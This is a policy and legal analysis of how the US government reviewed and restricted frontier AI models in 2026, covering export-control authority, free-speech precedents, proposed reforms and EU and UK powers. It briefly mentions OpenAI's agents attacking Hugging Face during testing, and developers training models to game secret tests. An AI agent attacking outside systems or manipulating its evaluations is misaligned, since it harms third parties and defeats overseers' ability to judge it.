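Critics from different political camps have described the arrangement as de facto licensing. Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) called it a de facto involuntary licensing or preapproval regime, and said that the treatment of Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 had confirmed what it predicted when Trump signed the order. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, also called it de facto licensing. The left-leaning Center for American Progress argues that no single step created a licensing system but that the steps together amount to one, and that the export controls on Anthropic now serve as an implicit threat to every other developer.

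The claim that voluntary review works in practice as a licensing system is largely right for June and July, when two companies needed the government's agreement before they could widen access to their best models, and both waited for it. For the months since, the claim is plausible but much harder to support. The quiet releases in September and November are equally consistent with an ordinary voluntary review and with a licensing system that companies obey, since a threat can work without anyone repeating it.

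The arrangement was also less orderly than the word "licensing" suggests. A licensing system covers everyone who sells the product and specifies what applicants must show. Washington instead acted on particular models as worries arose, which Axios' *AI+ Government* described as a "shadow AI policy" of interventions without clear rules. This is better described as case-by-case permission, which burdens fewer companies than licensing would but gives those companies less protection.

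### Secrecy, speed and the objections to them

Officials have some good reasons for keeping parts of the process secret. A developer that knew the test questions could train its model to do well or badly on them. An enemy might also learn from a published test which attacks worry the NSA. The sources who spoke to the Daily Signal mentioned national security and added that the framework would keep changing as the technology developed.

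The need for speed is an even better argument. A model that can break into well-defended networks may arrive only months after one that can't, while Congress has passed none of the main bills on frontier models. In June, officials issued an order three days after a launch. If the danger had been as grave as Sacks said, a procedure with months of public comment would have been useless.

Neither argument applies to everything the administration has kept secret. Test questions lose their value once people see them, but a time limit or a list of possible outcomes can be published without that problem. De Mooy writes that the administration also reportedly told CAISI, days after Trump signed the order, to stop publishing its assessments of models, although CAISI did publish its joint work on China's Kimi K3 in July. Aya Ibrahim of the AI Now Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, objects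 that the public cannot judge whether the benchmarks are relevant or good.

Secret rules also favour the companies that have seen them. *The rules for reviewing frontier AI models are secret* (Stan, 2026) reports that in September more than 25 organisations from the left and right asked the White House to publish the framework. They argued that secrecy entrenches the biggest developers, since smaller and open-source companies were mostly absent from the preview. OpenAI can ask what the threshold is, but a start-up that doesn't know it can't tell investors whether its next model will face a month's review.

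The partner lists raise a similar problem among customers. De Mooy counted about 100 organisations with access to restricted models by early August, and nobody had published the criteria for choosing them. A bank with access can repair its systems before a rival without it. The Center for American Progress gives a hypothetical example in which officials name the Republican National Committee a trusted partner before an election but leave out the Democratic National Committee. There is no evidence that anything like this has happened, but under present rules it could happen without the public finding out.

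Under the order, the NSA's director both sets the standard for a covered model and decides which models meet it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) argues that this leaves nobody outside the agency with the expertise and access to catch a mistake. The NSA also has its own use for models that find secret software flaws. Representative Lori Trahan would give the job to a civilian agency, where she thinks people could see and question its work. That agency would still need the NSA's help to judge the most advanced attacks.

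### Proposed cures

*Published criteria.* De Mooy would have the government publish the kinds of ability that trigger a review, the standard of evidence, and the steps by which the NSA's director decides. The Federation of American Scientists wants NIST to publish criteria for trusted partners based on what an organisation does, such as running a water system or maintaining software that millions of people use. Published criteria would help small organisations most, because they have nobody in Washington to argue for them. They would also make the imagined favour to a political party hard to justify.

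A review deadline has little effect unless it sets a default outcome for when time runs out. De Mooy wants the developer to be free to release the model at that point, unless officials invoke a specific legal power and state their grounds. The opposite default would let officials block a model by doing nothing. But a default of release gives the developer a reason to answer questions slowly, so the countdown should pause while officials wait for information they have reasonably requested.

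A 30-day limit would not have shortened either of the summer's restrictions, though, since one lasted 19 days and the other 13. The lack of warning did more harm to the companies and their customers, who learned overnight that the government could cut off a supplier. Requiring the government to give notice before acting, except in a real emergency, would have helped them more than a deadline.

*Written reasons.* De Mooy proposes that every review end in one of five outcomes:

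- release
- release with conditions
- limited deployment
- a delay of fixed length while officials gather more evidence
- restriction under a named legal power

Officials would explain each decision in writing and redact only what national security requires. This would have made the largest difference in June. If the letter had described the finding, Anthropic could have immediately shown officials that other models did the same, or fixed the fault if they did not. Having to explain in writing why Fable 5 was more dangerous than GPT-5.5 might also have made officials notice that they had no explanation.

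Anthropic is working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others to draft a shared scale that could provide terms for stating such reasons. The scale rates a bypass on four points: how much it adds to what an attacker can do with existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could turn it into a real attack, and how easily someone could obtain it. By Anthropic's account, the June finding would score low on the first point. However, companies should not set the scale alone, because the scores would also determine how quickly they have to act.

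*Independent assessors.* The Federation of American Scientists proposes bringing in federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory and the Software Engineering Institute at Carnegie Mellon University. They have secure facilities and experience of both AI and cybersecurity, and they don't depend on money from AI developers. Officials would still make the final decision. Using the centres would add some time and cost, but they would probably catch technical errors well. They would be a weaker check on political errors because they depend largely on government contracts, many from the Defense Department, which includes the NSA.

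De Mooy wants developers to be able to appeal a restriction to another government authority. The appeal would have to be very fast, because one that took two months would have been worthless to Anthropic in June. A sensible version might give a small panel with security clearances about a week to decide, and keep the restriction in place during that time if officials have shown some evidence of serious danger. The panel would need its own technical staff, or it would have to rely on the testers whose work it was checking.

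All of this depends on people knowing that a review took place. De Mooy asks for yearly figures on how many models officials reviewed, how long the reviews took and what officials decided, with prompt public notice whenever a review ends in restriction. Under this proposal, an agency that failed to report would have to notify Congress or an inspector general, and repeated failure would end its authority until Congress renewed it. The yearly figures would show whether the autumn models were reviewed, without revealing how to attack anything.

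The president could adopt most of these changes by publishing the framework and amending his order, but a later president could undo them just as quickly, as Trump did with Biden's order on AI. The Center for American Progress therefore wants Congress to write them into law. Such a law might give the executive branch a clear but temporary power to restrict a model. It might also require disclosure, provide for court review and perhaps let Congress overrule the executive branch. At the end of September, Trump still opposed federal legislation, and Congress was deadlocked.

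## Legal power to stop a release, and its free-speech limits

Until Congress passes a law that lets officials stop an AI release, American officials who want to do so have to use statutes written for other purposes. In June 2026 the Commerce Department chose export controls, which let it act against a single company within hours. But export law governs the transfer of goods and knowledge to foreigners, while a hosted model stays on its developer's computers and users receive only its output.

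### How export control works

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 gives the president power over exports of "items", meaning goods, software and technology, as the law firm Freshfields explains in *Remote Access or Remote Possibility?* (2026). The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) applies the act through regulations, which define "technology" as information needed to develop, produce or use something, such as the process for making an advanced chip.

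Most American products are exported without a licence. An exporter generally needs one only if BIS has listed the item as controlled for the destination, or if the rules forbid the particular buyer or use.

BIS's *§ 734.13 Export* (2016) defines an export as sending an item out of the United States in any manner. It also counts releasing technology or source code to a foreign person inside the country, which it calls a "deemed export". If a company in Texas shows a controlled chip design to an engineer from India, that counts as an export to India. The deemed-export rule excludes object code, the form of a program that a machine runs and people can't easily read. According to BIS's *Deemed Exports*, the rule also exempts US citizens, permanent residents and "protected individuals", a group that includes refugees.

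A deemed export requires a "release". Under BIS's *15 C.F.R. § 734.15* (2016), a release happens when a foreign person inspects an item in a way that reveals technology or source code, or when someone shares either with them in speech or writing.

BIS usually adds a control by publishing a rule, but it can act much faster by sending an "is informed" letter. If officials decide that an item may reach a forbidden use or user, they write privately to the company, which then immediately needs a licence for the transactions described in the letter. The public gets no chance to comment. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* notes that Commerce has used such letters fairly regularly for chip sales to particular Chinese buyers, often before issuing a broader public rule. A company has good reason to comply before contesting a letter, because a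 wilful violation can bring up to 20 years in prison.

### Weights, dangerous answers and remote use

Export law applies differently to a model's weights, to its answers and to the act of using it.

Export controls fit a model's weights best. Rozenshtein calls the weights the actual technology item, so sending a copy to a foreign laboratory would be an export, and giving a foreign employee in California access to them would probably be a deemed export. In January 2025, the Biden administration added the weights of some advanced models to the export control list. That May, the Commerce Department said it would rescind the rule, and it has not enforced it. Controlling the weights wouldn't affect ordinary users, who never receive them, but it would affect the developer's foreign researchers, including some who might be needed to fix the problem that worried the government.

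Open weights are harder to control because the regulations exclude technology and software that anyone can obtain freely. Once a developer has posted the weights, the regulations don't cover later downloads. It is less clear whether BIS could stop the first posting. Officials could argue that unpublished weights are still a controlled item when the developer uploads them, and the developer could answer that the upload itself makes them public.

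A model's answers can also count as technology. Rozenshtein suggests that if BIS controls a kind of software for attacking computers, an answer needed to build that software may be controlled too. A strength of this theory is that the user plainly receives the answer. It could support a licence requirement for certain answers, but it is a weak basis for blocking unrelated uses of the same model, such as a lawyer in Toronto drafting contracts. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that the June letter named two models but no particular outputs or controlled items they might help to build.

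The case for using export controls is weakest for remote use. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS said that remote use of cloud software is not an export if the provider transfers no technology or source code. The opinions were still on the BIS website in June, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). In 2016 BIS added that potential access to technology does not count as a release of it. Fable's users never see its weights or source code.

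The government's best reply is that a foreign developer can use remote access for distillation. Harvard Law Review compares this with object code, from which a skilled engineer can sometimes reconstruct the source code. BIS leaves object code out of the deemed-export rule despite that possibility, so the possibility of distillation shouldn't make every conversation a release. The comparison is imperfect because distillation may be much easier on a large scale. But that difference would justify controls only on customers who send millions of suspicious questions, which most foreign users don't do.

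### The two legal grounds of the June letter

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Anthropic to apply for an "individually-validated license" before giving any foreign person access to the two models. Bloomberg's *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) reported that he threatened criminal and civil penalties. He cited two legal powers.

One section of the act lets Commerce place interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. A new kind of model fits that description fairly well, but the section also provides for consultation between agencies and public notice. Four House members, two from each party, asked in a letter whether Commerce had followed that process and whether it had tested other models, including open-weight ones, against the same standard (Rep. Liccardo's office, *Recent Application of Export Administration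 Regulations*, 2026). Even if Commerce followed every step, the section gives it power only over exports and doesn't settle whether remote use is an export.

The other power concerns military intelligence. Under section 744.22 of the regulations, BIS can require a licence if there is an unacceptable risk that an item will serve "military-intelligence" purposes in China, Russia or a few other countries. The fit is poor in several ways:

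- Lutnick's order applied to foreigners from every country, including close allies.
- The rule defines military-intelligence use narrowly, as work on certain military items that supports an armed force's intelligence service.
- Officials review applications under this rule with a presumption of denial. That is sensible for Russian military intelligence but hardly for a British hospital.

Mayer Brown is more sympathetic to part of the government's case. It finds some factual basis for the fear that foreign military intelligence services would use these models, given their reported hacking abilities. But it calls a worldwide requirement on these grounds unprecedented.

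The letter was therefore defensible as a control on weights, but it probably exceeded Commerce's authority when it covered ordinary remote use. BIS can reverse an advisory opinion, but it would need to explain why it now reads the same regulation differently. Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, says the underlying difficulty is that access to a capability crosses the border while the technology stays in the country.

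### The Remote Access Security Act

Congress has been considering a bill on almost exactly this point. The House passed the Remote Access Security Act by 369 votes to 22 on 12 January 2026, according to Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026). The bill would let BIS regulate remote access as well as exports. Its main target is Chinese companies that rent advanced American chips over the internet because they can't legally buy them.

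Mayer Brown argues that the bill matters to the June letter because Congress would have little need to grant a power that Commerce already had. The argument has some force, but the government can fairly answer that legislators sometimes pass a law to remove doubt about an existing power, and that courts usually give little weight to bills that haven't become law. The Senate sponsors explain the bill in *Senators McCormick and Wyden Introduces Remote Access Security Act* (2025), from Sen. McCormick's office, by saying that the 2018 act does not explicitly address remote access, which is compatible with either view.

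Whether the bill would have made the June order lawful depends on which version passes. The House text covers foreign persons who access an item remotely over a network, which could include Fable users. The narrower Senate text covers the use of rented cloud infrastructure to access items on the control list, according to PRIA's online summary, *Remote Access Security Act*. Fable is neither rented infrastructure nor, as far as the public knows, a listed item. *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)*, a brief from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, describes the Senate definition as too narrow even for its main purpose of controlling computing power.

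At the end of July the bill was still waiting for a Senate vote. Freshfields thought it had a meaningful chance of passing, perhaps as part of the annual defence bill, although an earlier version had stalled in the Senate in 2024. Like the other pending bills, it will lapse in January if Congress hasn't passed it. If it passes, BIS will still have to write detailed rules, which will concern only foreigners.

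### Legion LegalTech v. United States

The only known lawsuit directly challenging the June order came from an Anthropic customer, and Anthropic did not join it. The customer, Legion LegalTech, is a San Jose company that makes software for lawyers, and some of its developers are Canadians working in Canada. On 23 June it asked a federal court in Washington to set the order aside, calling the damage "immediate, irreparable, and existential", according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026).

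MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026) lists Legion's claims that the government exceeded its powers under the export act and an older emergency-powers law, and that it broke the Administrative Procedure Act, the usual basis for challenging an agency's decision. The last claim faces a serious obstacle because Congress exempted export control from most of the Administrative Procedure Act, including its provisions on court review. A challenger must usually show instead that officials plainly went beyond what the statute allows.

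Few challengers succeed. In *Federal Express Corporation v. U.S. Department of Commerce* (2022), the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, rejected FedEx's challenge to Commerce's reading of the export act, partly out of deference on national security. *Out of Control*, a Chicago Journal of International Law article about a different export rule, calls such challenges in American courts relative long shots. Legion's argument that remote use isn't an export seems stronger than FedEx's case was, because BIS had said much the same for years.

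Legion's larger problem may be that Commerce lifted the order a week after Legion sued. A court normally won't rule on a dispute that has ended, but a defendant can't always avoid a ruling by voluntarily stopping the challenged conduct, especially if it may do the same thing again. Lutnick kept that possibility open. In the letter lifting the controls, Commerce "reserves the right to reevaluate" its decision and the need for a new licence requirement, as quoted in Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026). By early December there was no publicly reported ruling on whether the June order was lawful.

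### What the free-speech rulings decided

A statute that clearly covered remote use would still have to satisfy the First Amendment's protection of free speech. American courts are especially hostile to prior restraint, in which an official stops speech before it happens instead of punishing it afterwards. In a 1965 film censorship case, the Supreme Court ruled that a licensing system for speech needs short deadlines and quick court review. Five later cases are relevant to AI models.

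In *New York Times v. United States* (1971), the Nixon administration tried to stop two newspapers from publishing a secret history of the Vietnam War. The Supreme Court refused to block publication, by six votes to three, because the government had not met its heavy burden of justifying the restraint. Justice Potter Stewart wrote that he could not say publication would "surely result in direct, immediate, and irreparable damage". Some justices also stressed that Congress had not authorised such an order.

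In *United States v. Progressive* (1979), a federal judge in Wisconsin temporarily barred a magazine from printing an article about how a hydrogen bomb works. He accepted that the article was not a do-it-yourself guide, but thought it might help a medium-sized country build a bomb faster, which is close to what AI testers now call uplift. The Atomic Energy Act allowed such an order. Other people then published similar information, the government dropped the case, and the magazine printed the article. The appeals court never ruled on the merits, so the decision has little weight as precedent.

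Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student in California, wanted to publish an encryption program, but the government required him to get an export licence first. In 1999 a federal appeals panel ruled two to one that the licensing scheme was an unconstitutional prior restraint on source code, because it gave officials too much discretion and applicants too little protection. The full court then withdrew that opinion to rehear the case. The government relaxed its rules before the rehearing, and a lower court dismissed the case in 2003. The withdrawn opinion is not binding law, although people often cite *Bernstein* as having settled that code is speech.

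*Junger v. Daley* (2000) is a stronger precedent. Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to post encryption programs on his website. Another appeals court held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas, and compared code to a musical score, which most people can't read. The court sent the case back to the lower court without striking down the export rules, and noted that what a program can do matters when a judge weighs the government's interest in controlling it.

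*Rice v. Paladin* (1997) concerned liability after publication. A contract killer followed a published murder manual to kill three people in Maryland. The appeals court held that free speech did not bar the victims' families from suing the publisher for aiding the murders. For the purposes of that early ruling, the publisher had accepted that it intended criminals to use the book. It settled in 1999 and agreed to stop selling the book.

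#### Applying the rulings to models

| Ruling | Publishing weights | Serving a model | Blocking one kind of answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| *New York Times* | If weights are speech, a ban needs proof of grave and immediate harm | Hard to justify silencing every answer | Easier, if officials can show the harm those answers would do |
| *Progressive* | A ban has a better chance if a statute authorises it | Little support for closing a whole model | The closest support, for weapon designs |
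| *Bernstein* | A licence would need clear limits, deadlines and court review | Less relevant, because users don't receive the model's code | Relevant if the answer is source code |
| *Junger* | Weights might have some protection, but their function counts | Less relevant, for the same reason | Code in an answer is protected, but its function counts |
| *Rice* | A developer that means to help criminals could be liable | So could one that knowingly serves them | Detailed instructions for crime can lose protection |

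Whether weights are speech is uncertain. Courts treated source code as speech in Bernstein and Junger because programmers read it, but nobody reads a file of several hundred billion numbers to learn its author's ideas. Researchers do study and modify weights, however, and a university that publishes a model would have a better claim to protection than a company that only sells one. Courts may give weights some protection, but much less than they would give a paper explaining how to train them.

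The free-speech argument for protecting a hosted model rests mainly on its answers and on the users who want to read them. Courts have barely begun to address this argument. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida declined to hold that a chatbot's output was speech, in the early stages of a lawsuit over a teenager's suicide. Other judges may well disagree, particularly in a case about political answers. If they do, an order to block answers that explain how to spread a pathogen would be much easier to defend than an order to take the model offline, because blocking only those answers would leave other speech alone.

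### Function and viewpoint

Courts are usually more willing to uphold a government restriction on what something does than one on an opinion. They can uphold a rule aimed at function if it serves an important interest unrelated to suppressing speech and restricts speech no more than that interest requires. They almost never uphold a rule that favours one viewpoint. In 2001 a federal appeals court in New York applied this reasoning to software when it upheld an order against posting a program that decrypted DVDs. The court accepted that the program was speech, but found that the order targeted the program's ability to unlock films.

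The same approach would help defend a rule about models that can break into a hardened network, but not a rule about "harmful" political answers.

The distinction is weaker for text. A ban on answers about making nerve agents applies because of their subject, so a court would probably examine it more strictly than a rule about a working program, though the ban might still survive. In 2010 the Supreme Court upheld a ban on giving expert advice to foreign terrorist groups, even when the advice was about peaceful methods. But that ruling concerned people who work with known terrorist groups, while most of a model's users are strangers with ordinary purposes.

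Officials can also use a rule about what a system does to punish a company for its opinions. *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (Huamani, 2026) reports an August ruling by Judge Rita Lin on the Pentagon's decision to label Anthropic a supply-chain risk. The Pentagon's stated reason concerned how the model functions, but Lin found that officials had no real basis for believing Anthropic would sabotage it, and had wanted to make an example of the company for criticising the government.

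Anthropic lost a separate, narrower case the following month. A divided appeals panel in Washington ruled that the Pentagon was justified in citing national security to exclude Claude from its supply chain, according to Law360's *DC Circ. Denies Anthropic's Security Risk Suit Against DOD*. Both cases were about what the military buys, and a government has more freedom as a customer than as a regulator. Together they suggest that citing security helps officials a good deal in court, but that a judge may question whether security was the real reason if officials have also announced a political motive. The June letter's lack of written reasons is therefore a legal weakness as well as a practical one.

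### Other American powers

The Defense Production Act of 1950 is better suited to making companies supply things than to stopping a release. It lets the president put defence orders ahead of others and allocate materials, services and facilities. President Biden used its information-gathering power in 2023 to make developers report on their largest models. The president can control a material's general distribution in the civilian market only after finding that it is scarce and essential to defence. Computing capacity might meet that test, but it is hard to see how a model could count as scarce when its developer can copy it at almost no cost.

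The International Emergency Economic Powers Act lets the president block many dealings with foreigners during a declared emergency. It reaches services more easily than export control does. American sanctions on Russia already cover some cloud services, according to the Harvard Law Review. But Congress has barred the president from using the act to restrict "informational materials", a term that may cover a model's answers. Legion has raised that argument in its lawsuit. The act would be most useful against a named foreign company or government, and much less useful for holding back a release to everyone.

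### The European Union and Britain

The EU has the clearest power. Since 2 August 2026, Article 93 of the AI Act has allowed the European Commission to require the developer of a general-purpose model to restrict the model, withdraw it from the market or recall it. The Act calls this a "request", but a developer that ignores it risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

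The Commission can first demand information, test the model and discuss remedies with the developer. If the developer offers adequate commitments, the Commission can make them binding and close the matter. This is much closer to a defined procedure than the June letter. The main limits of the Commission's power concern timing. It does not approve models before release, the Act generally excludes research and testing before a model reaches the market, and a recall comes too late once open weights have been downloaded.

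Britain has no comparable power, and AISI cannot compel a developer to hand over a model. The Export Control Act 2002 lets ministers control transfers of software and technology abroad, but they can interfere with making information generally available to the public only when necessary. The National Security and Investment Act 2021 covers takeovers and purchases of sensitive assets, so the government could use it to stop a hostile buyer from acquiring a British AI company, but not to stop that company from launching a product.

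Britain's dependence on others became obvious in June, when the American order also cut off AISI while it was testing the models, according to The Next Web. A British veto might have little effect on the leading American developers, since they could withdraw from the British market and release elsewhere. It would matter more for a model developed in London.

### Where existing law reaches, and where it stops

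Existing American law applies most easily to biological and chemical weapons. The control list already includes technology for producing many dangerous pathogens and chemical precursors, so some of a model's answers could fall under it. A separate export rule on chemical and biological weapons applies worldwide, unlike the military-intelligence rule that Lutnick cited. BIS can also forbid Americans to support such weapons programmes even if they export nothing, which would avoid the dispute over remote use. Since 1999 it has been a federal crime to teach someone how to make a weapon of mass destruction while knowing that the person intends to use it for certain crimes. These rules suit orders to cut off a suspicious customer or block a type of answer, but they don't give officials a general power to delay a model's release.

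In the cyber domain, BIS controls some intrusion software and the technology for developing it, and it can act when a foreign military intelligence service is the likely user. Ordinary criminals are harder to reach, because an order covering only foreigners would miss domestic criminals and burden many harmless customers abroad. To reach them, Congress would have to create a power based on what a model can do and how it is released, regardless of the user's nationality.

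These laws largely don't cover autonomous execution. When OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, there was no foreign buyer, no published file and no customer asking for forbidden help. California could sue afterwards under general law, but no federal statute let an official inspect the test environment beforehand or order the company to shut it down. A law requiring containment during testing would raise fewer free-speech problems than a ban on release, because it would regulate how a company runs its computers.

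Stopping the release of open weights requires legislation in every risk domain, because officials have to act before publication, when export law is least certain and the objection to prior restraint is strongest. A statute would have the best chance in court if it named the dangerous abilities, required officials to prove that the particular model has them, and gave the developer a hearing before a judge within days. It could also let the developer publish its research and a weaker version of the model in the meantime.
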